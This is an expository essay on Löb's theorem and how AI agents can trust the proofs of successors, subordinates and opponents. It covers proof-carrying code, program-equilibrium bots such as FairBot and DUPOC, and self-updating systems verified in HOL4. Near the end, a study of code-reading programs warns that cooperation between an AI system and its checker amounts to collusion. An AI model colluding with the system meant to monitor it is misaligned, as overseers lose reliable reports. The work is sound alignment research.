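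The remaining option is *proof-carrying code*, which George Necula developed with Peter Lee in the 1990s. B delivers a program with a proof about it. The machine that will run the program, the host, publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may read only certain parts of memory. When a program arrives, the host computes a formula from its instructions, called the *verification condition*. If this formula is true, every run of the program obeys the policy. B's proof must be a proof of exactly this formula. Once the checker accepts it, the host can run the program at full speed without checking each step.

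Suppose the program sorts network packets and reads byte 20, counting from zero, of any packet longer than 20 bytes. The formula is then roughly "if a packet has more than 20 bytes, byte 20 lies inside it", which is easy to prove. If someone changes the program to read byte 20 of any packet longer than 10 bytes, the host computes a different formula. That formula is false for a packet of 15 bytes, so the old proof doesn't prove it and no other valid proof can. Necula and Lee tried the method on packet-sorting programs written in assembly language in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996). The host checked each proof only once, before the program ran, and each check took between one and three milliseconds.

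The host derives the formula from the code it is about to run, so B can't prove compliance with the policy and then deliver code that violates it. The host also has the proof before the program starts, and one proof covers every later run. A therefore doesn't need the reflection step and doesn't have to be present for each decision.

This works only if B can settle in advance how the program will decide, and can prove the result. Suppose the delivered program is a reasoner that searches for proofs in T and acts on them. A proof that this program reaches G would have to go through A's five lines, including the reflection step. B would not need those lines to prove that the program never reads outside its memory, because that doesn't depend on whether the program's theorems are true. Similarly, B could deliver a program that closes the valve whenever the gauge passes a fixed level, whatever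 the rest of the program has concluded. Löb's theorem is an obstacle only to guarantees that depend on the truth of theorems nobody has proved yet.

### Rogers and Demski on whether there is an obstacle

Rogers accepts Löb's theorem and the mathematics in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper but denies that they create a problem for A. The argument in *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* relies on what Rogers calls the *semantic map*, which links formulas to things the agent can identify in its environment. Soundness is a claim about this map, so Rogers places belief in soundness outside the logic.

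According to Rogers, every agent that lets its conclusions guide its actions already relies on such a belief, whether or not it can prove the belief. Rogers compares this to Hume's problem of induction. No purely logical argument shows that our inferences about the consequences of our actions will be correct, yet we keep making them. If A already believes that T is sound, that belief covers any proof in T, whoever wrote it. A can therefore delegate proofs to a subordinate with more computing power and rely on the results. Rogers adds that an agent should test the belief against the environment and, when its conclusions fail, revise the logic, the map or its degree of confidence.

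Demski replied that a belief makes no difference unless the agent does something with it. He argued that if we give the paper's agent a semantic map "in its back pocket", all the paper's proofs still hold. Rogers had said that the agent's reasoning doesn't change. Demski saw two ways to read this, and thought Rogers could intend neither. Either the agent concludes that its own logic is sound without using the map, in which case it is inconsistent by Gödel's theorem, or the agent stays as it was and still won't build B, and only its designers stop worrying.

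Rogers and Demski made some progress on whether the belief can be written into the logic. Rogers's post says that adding it as an axiom makes the system inconsistent. Demski pointed out that this depends on the axiom. If T is sound, one can safely add "T is sound", which gives a stronger system, T′, that asserts the soundness of T but not of T′. Adding "T *together with this axiom* is sound" almost always leads to contradiction. Rogers accepted the correction and suggested that A and B could both hold the beliefs in T′ but accept only proofs in T. Demski answered that proofs already in hand had never been the problem. For proofs nobody had seen yet, the agents would be using one system and endorsing only a weaker one, which was the original obstacle. Rogers agreed that this restated Löb's theorem but didn't consider it an obstacle.

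By then Demski and Rogers were disagreeing about what trust is. Demski held that A trusts B if A willingly relies on B for "mission-critical tasks". The paper's simplest agents can't trust even an exact copy of themselves in this sense, which Demski took as a reason to look for better agents and Rogers took as a reason to reject the definition. Rogers argued that agents do trust their own reasoning, and that one that didn't would waste its time second-guessing itself, so a definition on which nobody can trust themselves must be wrong. Rogers proposed instead that trusting B means being ready to act on B's proofs, provided the logic is sound. Rogers acknowledged that this covers only what B says, and treated what B does as a separate problem.

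Demski doubted that one could postpone that problem. He took solving the obstacle to mean "being able to actually decide to delegate", which requires a design for an agent that does so. If B may act only on proofs in T, he said, A has solved the problem by making B less intelligent. If A has the same restriction, A can't prove in T that delegating is all right, and the obstacle returns. He suspected that the part Rogers had set aside was bound to fail. Rogers replied that making a subordinate act acceptably on its reasoning is a general form of the problem of aligning AI with its users' aims, and that it would be big news if Löb's theorem had any bearing on it.

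Demski later returned to the thread and wrote that he had been doing "something wrong and silly" in insisting on a definition of trust that forces the obstacle. He noted that the original paper says only that Löb's theorem *naively* seems to present an obstacle. But he also said that he hadn't reread the whole discussion and still didn't understand Rogers's approach, so he wasn't agreeing that Rogers had supplied the missing design.

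A's five-line argument helps to show where each of them is right. Rogers's account fits well if A is a human engineer. She isn't confined to T, so if she believes that T is sound, she can take the reflection step and conclude that building B will lead to G. Löb's theorem shows only that T can't prove its own soundness, which doesn't make her belief unreasonable.

Suppose A is a machine that acts only on proofs in T. Its designers may be certain that T is sound, but A has no proof of this, so it never builds B. Demski's complaint applies here. The designers can change A so that it also acts on proofs in T′, and it can then build a B that acts on proofs in T. But if B is to have the improved design too, it will also act on proofs in T′, and A will need a proof in T′ that T′ is sound, which Löb's theorem rules out. So I think the answer depends on whether A has to satisfy its own proof requirement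 when it decides to build B.

Rogers's comparison with induction also conflates two doubts. The first is whether T's axioms fit the world, which the thought experiment assumes. The second comes from T's inability to prove its own reflection principles, which remains even if every axiom is true. Rogers's worry about second-guessing doesn't follow from Löb's theorem either. When A itself finds a proof that an action leads to G, it can act on that proof at once.

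The derivation supports Rogers on the separate problem. Line 2 of the argument is that B obeys the proof requirement, and line 4 is that provable sentences are true. The valve could have a perfect gate while A still lacked a reflection principle, or the reverse. Nothing in the derivation suggests that securing B's obedience is impossible. Whether the valve moves only after the checker has accepted a proof is a question about B's code and circuits, and A may be able to answer it in T without assuming that T's theorems are true. But Demski is right that A needs both lines before it can delegate.

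A later commenter in the thread proposed wrapping B in a verifier, and doing the same for any agent B employs. This would help secure B's obedience at every stage. The human engineer could then rely on the whole chain, because she already accepts the reflection step. A machine confined to T could check each proof as it arrived, but still couldn't approve the chain in advance.

### Knowing that a proof exists

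Early in the exchange, Demski asked whether Rogers meant to change the condition under which the agent acts. Weaver had examined such a change in 2013. He imagines a machine, M, that may perform a certain action once it has verified a sentence X. M builds an assistant that looks for proofs in M's own formal system, and the assistant reports that it has proved X. M knows that the assistant reasons correctly within the system, so it knows that X is provable, but it can't infer X from that. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it already knows that the check will succeed.

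M can get into the same position without an assistant. It might have a short proof that a proof of X exists, and a procedure for writing that proof out, even though the proof itself would be astronomically long. M then knows that it could prove X but is still not allowed to act.

Weaver's first remedy changes the rule for when M may act and leaves its logic alone. Whenever X permits an action, "X is provable" permits it too. M gains no new axioms, so Löb's theorem is no objection. M never concludes that X is true, but it acts as it would if it had. This puts the belief in soundness that Rogers describes into the machine's rule for acting. It also partly achieves the design that Demski wanted, at least for an assistant that only proves things.

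The remedy doesn't cover every case in which action seems justified. M might prove "either X is true or X is provable". The action looks fine in either case, but M can't in general derive X or "X is provable" from this, so it isn't permitted to act. M might also prove that it can prove X(n) for each number n, without being able to prove that X(n) holds for all n. Weaver shows that no consistent system of the relevant kind can always get from the first to the second. Let X(n) be "n does not encode a proof that 0 = 1". M can prove that X(n) is provable for every n, because if n encodes no such proof, a finite calculation confirms it, and if n does encode one, the system is inconsistent and proves everything. Deriving "no number encodes a proof that 0 = 1" from this would prove the system consistent, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

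More generous licences soon fail. One could tell M to delete every mention of provability from a sentence before deciding what the sentence permits. But ordinary arithmetic proves that if it proves its own consistency, then it proves 0 = 1. Deleting the mentions of proof turns this into "if arithmetic is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false. One could also call an action permitted if it leads to G *or* if it is provably permitted. From this definition, T proves that if an action is provably permitted, it is permitted. By Löb's theorem, T then proves that every action is permitted, including the one that floods the building.

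Even Weaver's modest rule doesn't let A build B. A would need a proof in T that building B leads to G, or a proof that such a proof exists. The first three lines of A's argument show only that *if* A builds B, T will prove that some action of B's is good. That proof would be about an action A can't yet name, not about building B.

Weaver treats delegated action as a harder problem than using an assistant. With an assistant, M has to accept a judgement the assistant has already made. To let B act, A has to affirm in advance every judgement B might make. Weaver's simplest answer is to forbid B to act, so that B only thinks and A takes all the actions. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its own code it may rewrite. If B must act, Weaver thinks any solution to the problem as posed will probably look nonstandard, as his own does. A commenter in *Seeking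 Collaborators* has lost interest in the Löbian approach because results about probabilistic agents seem strong enough, with "much less suspicious-looking solutions".

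## Proofs about what an agent will do

A proof that B will close the valve may change what B does, because B can find the proof and its program may respond to it, whereas a proof that the tank will hold 90 units has no effect on the tank. Theorems about what agents will do are hard to avoid. An agent that compares its options has to reason about actions it will end up rejecting, and one that delegates has to reason about its successor's actions. Two agents that deal with each other have to reason about each other's actions.

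### Five dollars or ten

In the *five-and-ten problem*, an agent can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. It knows the rules of the game and its own program, and it reasons in the formal system T. In a simple version, the program looks for a proof in T of the sentence S: "If the agent takes $5, it gets $5, and if the agent takes $10, it gets nothing." If T proves S, the agent takes $5. Otherwise it takes $10.

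This looks safe, since a sound system shouldn't prove that $10 is worth nothing. But T does prove S:

1. Suppose T proves S. The agent then finds the proof and takes $5.
2. The agent gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
3. The agent doesn't take $10, so the second half is true as well. (In formal logic, "if P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false.)
4. So if T proves S, then S is true. This argument uses only the agent's program and the rules of the game, so T can carry it out.
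5. By Löb's theorem, T proves S.

The agent finds the proof and takes $5. The proof is valid, S is true, and the agent has followed its program, but it gets $5 less than it could have. It needed to know what it *would* get if it took $10. It can't learn that from the second half of S, which is true only because the agent doesn't take $10. Researchers call a proof like this *spurious*.

A more flexible agent might try to prove what each option pays and act on the first complete comparison it finds. "If the agent takes $10, it gets $10" follows directly from the rules, so the agent might well prove it before any spurious statement. But its winnings would then depend on the order in which it examines proofs.

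The proof requirement alone doesn't have this weakness. Suppose B opens the valve for six minutes because T proves "if B opens the valve for six minutes, the level never exceeds 100". The condition is true because B does open the valve, so if T is sound, the level never exceeds 100. Spurious proofs mislead B only about the options it rejects. That is still a problem for a trustor who wants the best option, or whose tank will run dry if a spurious proof leads B not to fill it.

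### Doing what one has proved one will not do

The usual fix adds a step before the agent compares actions. For each available action, the agent looks for a proof that it will not take that action. If it finds one, it takes that action immediately.

Suppose T still proved S for an agent with this extra step. Taking $10 pays $10 under the rules but nothing according to S, so T could prove that the agent doesn't take $10. The agent would find that proof and take $10, so T would have proved a falsehood. This can't happen if T is sound, so T doesn't prove S. A real agent has to limit both searches, and the search in the extra step has to go further than the search for comparisons, because getting from S to "the agent doesn't take $10" takes a few more lines of proof.

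The repair makes B vulnerable to false proofs. Suppose B has the extra step, and one of its options is to open the valve for nine minutes, which overfills the tank. If a false axiom or a bug in the checker lets through a proof that B will not do this, B does it. Someone could therefore cause a flood deliberately by getting a fake proof of this kind past the checker.

The repair also limits what A can find out. A would like a proof that B never opens the valve for nine minutes. If T had such a proof and it was short enough for B to find, B would find it and open the valve. So if T is sound, A needs either a stronger system or a proof too long for B to find. A similar limit applies when B tries to predict its own choice, because a proof that it will choose one option would also show that it won't choose the others.

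Another idea is to make the agent occasionally act at random. It then takes the $10 with some positive probability, so claims about its average winnings from taking $10 are no longer vacuous. The agent will sometimes pick the wrong note, which may be tolerable. A predictor that runs a copy of the agent is harder to handle. The copy matches the original only if both use the same source of randomness, and a designer who builds that into the problem has more or less told the agent where its copies are.

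One could also hide the agent's program from it and represent its decision by an unknown quantity. T then can't prove what the agent will do, so this kind of spurious proof doesn't arise. But the agent also can't recognise its own program elsewhere, for example inside a machine that predicts it, so someone has to tell it every place where its decision has an effect.

### The button that nobody presses

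In the *procrastination paradox*, the goal is for some agent to press a button at least once, on any day. A new agent takes over each day, and all the agents have the same program and reason in T. Let P(n) be the sentence "some agent presses the button on day n or later". The agent on day n presses the button unless T proves P(n + 1). This rule is sensible if pressing takes some effort.

If T is sound, the rule ensures that somebody presses the button. If nobody ever did, every agent would have had a proof in T that somebody would press it later, and all those proofs would have false conclusions.

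Now suppose the agents also trust their own system, so that T proves, for every n, "if T proves P(n), then P(n) is true". Today's agent, on day n, can then argue as follows:

1. Tomorrow's agent will either press the button or have a proof of P(n + 2).
2. If it presses the button, P(n + 1) is true.
3. If it has a proof of P(n + 2), then P(n + 2) is true, and so P(n + 1) is true.
4. P(n + 1) is therefore true in either case, and today's agent can leave the button alone.

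Every agent finds this proof, so nobody ever presses the button. T can prove that every agent finds the proof, so it also proves that nobody will press the button and is therefore inconsistent.

Step 3 causes the problem because it uses a reflection principle for T's own theorems. Löb's theorem already casts doubt on such principles, and the paradox shows how agents with too much self-trust might behave. Without doing anything reckless, they may leave a job undone while each has a proof that someone will do it. Any scheme that lets agents trust successors of the same design has to avoid this failure.

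Giving each agent a weaker system than the one before helps only if the sequence of agents ends. Suppose the agent on day n reasons in a system Tₙ that proves the reflection principle for Tₙ₊₁ but not for itself. With infinitely many agents, the four steps are still valid, so no agent presses the button. A last agent would press it, because it has no successor to rely on.

A deadline works in much the same way. If somebody must press the button by day 30, the agent on day 30 can't pass the job on. The agent on day 29 can work out that its successor will press by tracing the successor's steps in the program, so it needs no reflection principle. The button then goes unpressed until day 30, when the last agent presses it. The deadline has to stay fixed, because if each agent may set a new one, they can put the job off for ever.

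Goals that only forbid something are less vulnerable. Suppose the goal is that the tank never overflows, and each agent must prove that its action that day won't cause an overflow and must leave a successor with the same rule. An overflow would have to happen on a particular day, and that day's agent would have proved its action safe. So if T is sound and its model of the tank is right, the tank never overflows. The button goal, by contrast, can fail without any agent breaking the rule on any particular day.

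### Two programs that read each other's code

Proofs about future acts can also help. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) uses a version in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. A player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so standard game theory predicts that both will defect.

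Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's source code before they choose. (Verifying that an opponent runs the code it shows is a separate problem.) A pair of programs is a *program equilibrium* if neither designer could gain by submitting a different program. Moshe Tennenholtz, who introduced the idea in 2004, showed that mutual cooperation can be such an equilibrium. His program cooperates if its opponent is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise, so adding a comment to just one copy makes both defect. A program could instead run its opponent to see what it does, but two programs that did this would simulate each other forever.

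In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) replaced the comparison of code with a search for a proof. Their program FairBot cooperates if Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard system of axioms for the whole numbers, proves that the opponent will cooperate with FairBot, and defects otherwise. If PA is sound, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only when its opponent does.

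Two FairBots cooperate when they meet. One might expect both of their searches to fail, since each seems to depend on the other cooperating first. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and all of them, like Critch, got it wrong at first. Suppose two people have written the two FairBots separately. Let X be "the first cooperates with the second" and Y be "the second cooperates with the first", and write □X for "PA proves X".

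1. By the design of the second program, □X → Y. By the design of the first, □Y → X.
2. If PA proves "X and Y", it proves X and it proves Y.
3. So if PA proves "X and Y", then Y and X are both true. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves □(X and Y) → (X and Y).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "X and Y".

Both programs find the proof and cooperate. Löb's theorem prevented A from trusting proofs that B had yet to find, but here it provides the proof that both programs need. The argument depends only on how each program responds to a proof, so they can be written in different programming languages. They can even use different formal systems, as long as both systems prove everything that some common system proves, and that common system supports the argument.

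FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it would get 3 instead of 2 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a serious fault and propose PrudentBot, which cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it and if a stronger system proves that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. The stronger system is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, and it defects against the program that always cooperates.

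PrudentBot needs the extra axiom because it has to establish that a search for a proof fails. FairBot defects against a constant defector because there is no proof that the defector will cooperate. But PA can't prove that no such proof exists, because that would prove PA's own consistency.

### Proofs of limited length

FairBot defects only if PA has no proof, of any length, that its opponent will cooperate, so no ordinary program could carry out its search. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, analyse a version that a computer could run in principle. DUPOC(k), short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", examines every text of up to k characters and defects if none of them proves that its opponent will cooperate. Two copies defect if k is 10, because no useful proof is that short, but they cooperate for every sufficiently large k.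 At talks to about 100 graduate students and faculty, roughly 95% of the audience predicted, after five minutes of discussion, that the copies would defect even when k is large.

The result relies on Critch's version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Let p[k] be a sentence about a number k. Suppose the system proves that, for every k above some threshold, p[k] is true if it has a proof of at most f(k) characters. If f(k) grows fast enough compared with the logarithm of k, the system proves p[k] for every k above some second threshold. For DUPOC, p[k] is "DUPOC(k) cooperates with itself" and f(k) is k.

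The formal system must be able to describe every computable function, allow abbreviations in proofs, and check a proof internally with an argument whose length is proportional to the proof's. It must also write the number k in about log k characters, as binary notation does. The proof has to mention k, and writing it as k strokes would use up the entire length allowed for the proof.

These results show that a large enough k exists but don't establish how large it must be. The time needed for an alphabetical search also grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues point out that two programs that start with the right proof would finish in a fraction of a second. They conjecture that an ordinary computer could run a version with a smarter search, but leave this as an open problem.

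In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) checked the cooperation result in Lean for one formal system. They used no abbreviations, and they replaced the assumption that internal checking takes proportional length with a proved bound that grows as the 16th power. Language models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of Lean. All the results rest on ten definitions, which a reader still has to check. The researchers proved what the programs would do without running them, because the searches are still impractical to run.

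### Bad prophecies

For large k, two copies of CUPOD(k), "cooperate unless proof of defection", defect against each other, even though CUPOD(k) cooperates by default and so looks friendlier than DUPOC(k). The argument is the same as before with cooperation and defection exchanged. If there is a short proof that they defect, they find it and defect, so by the bounded version of Löb's theorem, such a proof exists. The sentence that the two copies try to prove determines what they do, and their default action hardly matters.

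Critch and colleagues conjectured that when the two designs meet, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues prove this for their system, in which the symbols for "cooperate" and "defect" play exactly symmetrical roles. Swapping the two symbols throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The swap also turns DUPOC into CUPOD, so the two must choose opposite actions. Since DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, DUPOC must defect and CUPOD must cooperate.

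DIMCID(k) is meant to protect itself from exploitation. It looks for a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. Critch and colleagues posed the question of how it behaves against a constant cooperator as an easy exercise, and answered that both cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues show that this is wrong. The sentence DIMCID tries to prove is equivalent to "I defect or my opponent defects". A proof of "I defect" takes hardly any extra work to turn into a proof of this sentence, so if DIMCID can prove that it defects, it defects. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, it can prove that it defects, and so does defect, when k is large enough.

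That argument doesn't depend on the opponent, so DIMCID defects against everyone. The sentence about its cooperation is true because it doesn't cooperate, as in the five-and-ten problem. When DIMCID meets DUPOC, both defect and get 1 each. DUPOC would have cooperated with an opponent that it could prove cooperative, so DIMCID's precaution left it with a worse outcome. Specialists in these arguments made this mistake about a program a few lines long, which suggests that it is easy to make.

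### Language models as players

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models write programs for games of this kind, after first testing whether models could understand such programs. Each model read the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predicted whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84% of the time when they scrambled every name. Newer models have since outperformed all the models tested.

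In the main experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote Python programs that played ten rounds of a game. They then saw the opponent's code and the results, and wrote new programs, ten times in all. The researchers repeated this ten times for each pairing of three kinds of agent. They told one kind simply to maximise its score, another to do so without deceiving or exploiting its opponent, and the third to use deception where it helped.

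The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first round, and much less afterwards. The agents instead mostly adapted between rounds, writing programs that responded to the history of play. Another model, GPT-4o, judged only 9.9% of the later programs to be independent of the opponent's previous one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents settled on simple reciprocal strategies. The researchers then used the average scores to simulate populations in which successful kinds of agent spread. Populations in that game could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive kind. In the Coin Game, where players collect coins on a grid and can take each other's, the plain score-maximisers took over.

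The researchers used no formal verification, so this doesn't test cooperation through Löb's theorem. The games also lasted ten rounds, which gave players a reason to reciprocate that the one-shot game lacks. Correct predictions of an opponent 88% of the time are useful evidence, but FairBot's immunity to exploitation depends on its proof system proving no false theorems.

Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight fixed programs, including DUPOC and CUPOD, in the one-shot game. When programs could read each other's code, every simulated population ended in full cooperation. (Two of the pairings depend on an unsolved problem about proof lengths. With the opposite answer to the one the researchers assumed, 95.9% of populations did so.)

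They then gave the programs only partial information about their opponents. In one series, a program cooperated if it assigned at least 80% probability to facing an opponent it would cooperate with. Cooperation appeared abruptly as the information increased. Every equilibrium was mutual defection when the information removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, but every simulated population reached full cooperation at 48%. The researchers regard this as a warning, because cooperation between an AI system and the system meant to check it is collusion. If A employs one agent to report on another, A may prefer that they can't prove much about each other.

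### What the agent does with the proof

We can see how a theorem about an agent's action will affect that action by supposing the agent has just found a proof of the theorem and working out from its program what it does next.

If finding a proof of a theorem would make the theorem true, and the system can verify this, Löb's theorem guarantees that a proof exists. An agent that searches long enough finds the proof and acts on it. It then matters how the theorem becomes true. Two FairBots make it true by cooperating, while the agent in the five-and-ten problem makes it true by refusing the $10. The procrastinating agents don't fit this pattern, because a proof that someone will press the button removes the reason to press it today without making anyone press it later.

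If an agent would make a theorem false by finding its proof, a sound system has no proof of that theorem that the agent can find. Duclaux and colleagues give the example of AntiBot, which searches for a proof of at most k characters that it will defect against a copy of itself, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. It finds none, so it defects. The system can prove that AntiBot defects by checking every text of up to k characters and confirming that none is such a proof. This proof is longer than k characters, so AntiBot doesn't find it.

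A could use the same method on a B that does whatever it has proved it won't do. In principle, a long enough proof could show that this B will never open the valve for nine minutes. But going through every text in B's search is hopeless in practice, and nobody knows in general how much shorter than that a proof that the search fails can be. This question is tied to an open problem about the length of a system's shortest proof that none of its proofs up to a given length reaches a contradiction.

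The same test applies to ordinary backup systems. Suppose two controllers can each close A's valve, and each closes it unless T proves that the other will. A proof that the second controller closes the valve would have to show that T has no proof that the first one does. T can't prove this about itself, for the same reason that PA couldn't in PrudentBot's case. Both searches therefore fail, and both controllers close the valve, which is wasteful but safe.

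Now suppose a designer wants the controllers to trust each other, and adds the axiom that if T, including this axiom, proves that a controller will close the valve, then that controller will close it. By Löb's theorem, T now proves that each controller will close the valve. Each finds the proof about the other and so does nothing, and the tank overflows.

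## Systems that replace themselves

Someone, perhaps B itself, will eventually find a mistake in the program B uses to run A's tank, or a faster way to search for proofs, and will want to install a new version. If A's guarantee covers only the current program, it ends with that update, so A needs one that also covers every program B may later run.

Fallenstein and Kumar, in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism* (2015), describe the problem for an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with an updated version. A simple rule would keep it safe. The system installs an update only if both of these hold:

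- There is a proof that the new version behaves safely until it next invokes replacement.
- The new version's replacement mechanism, including its proof checker, has exactly the same text as the old one, or the new version has no such mechanism.

An engineer has to verify this arrangement only once. She shows that the first version is safe until its first replacement, that the checker accepts only valid proofs, and that the conclusions of valid proofs are true. The second version is then safe until the next replacement, because the checker accepted a proof that it would be. The second version contains the same mechanism, so the same argument covers the third version and each later one.

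The drawback is that nobody can use the mechanism to improve it. Suppose B's checker had been the version of Lean whose kernel accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture in July 2026. A corrected kernel has a different text, so the rule would have made B keep the faulty one until A replaced it by hand. The rule also rejects a checker that does the same job twice as fast.

A more general rule requires a proof that the new version is safe, including any replacement mechanism it contains, instead of a comparison of texts. B could then repair its checker. But the new version is safe only if every version it might install is also safe, and nobody has written those versions yet. The proof must therefore show that anything the new version's checker accepts will be true. This is a reflection principle, and Löb's theorem is an obstacle to proving it if all the versions reason in the same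 formal system.

### Weaker successors, and a number nobody knows

Giving each successor a weaker system gets around the theorem, but only for a limited number of updates. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus axioms to the effect that the theorems of Tₙ are true. At most three updates can follow a version that reasons in T₃, because a version that reasons in T₀ can't approve any successor that acts on its own proofs.

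The designer therefore has to decide at the start how many updates there will be. Starting at an infinite stage doesn't help much. Alan Turing and Solomon Feferman studied sequences of this kind that continue past the finite stages to a stage ω, which combines T₀, T₁, T₂ and the rest. A version at stage ω can approve a successor at any finite stage, but it has to pick one. If it picks T₁₀₀₀, at most a thousand further updates can follow. The updates must eventually end wherever the first version starts, because every descending sequence of stages is finite.

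Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *parametric polymorphism* lets all versions of the agent use the same formal system. A simple form of it adds to arithmetic a symbol κ, which stands for some whole number whose value no axiom gives. The resulting system, Tκ, also has a kind of axiom that says: if κ is greater than 0 and Tκ proves a statement about κ, then the statement is true of κ − 1.

Induction shows that these axioms are true whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, they are vacuously true. If they are true when κ is n, then everything Tκ proves is true of n. The axioms require nothing more than this when κ is n + 1, so they are true in that case too.

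Now let each version install a successor v only if Tκ proves "v and the versions it permits are safe for κ updates". Tκ can prove the same sentence about the first version:

1. If κ is 0, the first version only has to be safe until its first update, which the engineer verifies directly.
2. If κ is greater than 0, every v that the first version can install comes with a proof in Tκ that v is safe for κ updates.
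3. By the axiom, v is safe for κ − 1 updates.
4. Installing v uses up one update, so the first version is safe for κ updates.

The first version thus passes the test it applies to others, and it can install a copy of itself or something better. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the axiom applies only if κ > 0, and Tκ can't prove that κ > 0. If it could, it would have a full reflection principle for every statement that doesn't mention κ, and by Löb's theorem it would prove all of them.

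According to a comment under *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, such an agent never discovers anything about κ, so no later version will find that κ is too small and stop building successors. It can always build another like itself. But the agent can't conclude from its theorem about κ updates that the first version is safe for even one, because it can't prove that κ isn't 0. Only someone outside the system, who knows that Tκ's theorems are true of every number, can conclude that the first version is safe for any number of updates.

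### A copy of the logic inside the logic

Fallenstein and Kumar built the machinery for a related method, *model polymorphism*, in the proof assistant HOL4. Kumar had already led the verification of a HOL kernel. Fallenstein worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had published the research on tiling agents. One reason for the work, according to MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, is that researchers who study only the mathematics may misjudge where the engineering difficulties lie.

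The implementation involves the same logic twice. *Outer HOL* is the logic in which the user of HOL4 proves theorems. *Inner HOL* is a description of that logic, written in outer HOL as data. In outer HOL, "Suc x" is the number after x. Its inner counterpart is a tree that records a constant named "Suc" applied to a variable named "x". The notation ⌜φ⌝ stands for the inner counterpart of a formula φ. In the reflection principle "if ⌜φ⌝ is provable, then φ", the first half is about a tree, and the second half is about whatever φ is about, such as numbers, files or a tank.

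The proof of the principle has two parts. Kumar and colleagues had already proved one of them, that every theorem of inner HOL is true in all models. A *model* assigns a set to each type of object and a meaning to each constant. Their result isn't enough by itself, because a model can give the constants unexpected meanings. Suppose inner HOL proves the tree for "the level never exceeds 100". In some models, the name "level" may stand for something that satisfies the same axioms but isn't the level.

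The other part is therefore to build a model in which each inner name means the same as its outer namesake. A function called to_inner copies outer objects into the model as sets. It never sends two objects to the same set, and it adds a type tag so that a number can't be confused with, say, a list. Truth values and functions have their own copying rules because HOL fixes which sets represent them. For any formula, a program then works up from the smallest parts. For "Suc x", it assumes that the inner x stands for the copy of x and that the inner "Suc" stands for the copy of the successor function. From these assumptions it derives that the whole tree stands for the copy of x + 1. Fallenstein and Kumar call the result a *certificate theorem*. To satisfy such assumptions, the program replays the user's definitions inside inner HOL and adjusts the model after each one.

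If inner HOL proves ⌜φ⌝, then ⌜φ⌝ is true in every model, including this one, so φ itself is true by the certificate theorem. The program can prove the conditional "if inner HOL proves ⌜φ⌝, then φ" even when φ is false, in which case it amounts to the statement that inner HOL has no proof of ⌜φ⌝.

A stronger form of the principle covers a formula with a numeric variable, such as a version number v. A single theorem then establishes that, for every v, if inner HOL proves the formula for v, the formula is true of v. An updating system needs this form because its designer can't list in advance the versions people will propose.

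According to MIRI, the most important unexpected difficulty came from HOL's polymorphism, which lets one constant apply to many types. Equality, for example, can compare numbers or lists. The program handles this by building copies only for the finitely many instances that occur in the formula at hand. However, φ must not mention the outer HOL type formed by the sets that make up the model, because no model can contain a copy of the whole collection it is made from.

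### One more assumption, one fewer update

Gödel's theorem implies that HOL can't prove its own reflection principle from its ordinary axioms. Outer HOL therefore also assumes that there is a type large enough to hold the model. In standard set-theoretic terms, Fallenstein and Kumar assume that the type's size is a *strongly inaccessible cardinal*.

A cardinal is the size of a set. A cardinal is strongly inaccessible if it is larger than the set of whole numbers and can't be reached from below by the usual ways of making bigger sets. The set of all subsets of any smaller set is still smaller, and so is the union of any smaller collection of smaller sets. Infinity is similarly out of reach from the finite sizes, because forming sets of subsets and finite unions from finite sets only produces more finite sets. If a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists, the sets below it satisfy all the standard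 axioms of set theory. Those axioms therefore can't prove that one exists, unless they are inconsistent.

If outer HOL assumes one inaccessible cardinal, the reflection principle works only once, because the proofs outer HOL reflects on come from inner HOL, which has just the ordinary axioms. A second version whose safety proof is limited to those axioms can't use the reflection principle to justify a third. Inner HOL can assume inaccessible cardinals too, but outer HOL always has to assume one more than inner HOL does.

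Fallenstein and Kumar turn this to their advantage by counting. Let LCA(t), for "large-cardinal assumption", say roughly that there are t inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the one before. LCA(0) requires no inaccessible cardinals, only enough room for HOL's basic infinite type. Let Safe t v mean "version v, and any updates it permits, behave safely for t updates". The replacement mechanism installs v only if inner HOL proves this sentence:

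for every t, if LCA(t), then Safe t v.

The program's reflection principle is slightly weaker than one might hope. If inner HOL proves the sentence, then for every t, *LCA(t + 1)* implies Safe t v. The loss of one cardinal does not matter. The first version is called v₀.

1. The engineers verify Safe 0 v₀, which concerns v₀'s own behaviour before any update.
2. For any t, they assume LCA(t + 1) and try to show Safe (t + 1) v₀.
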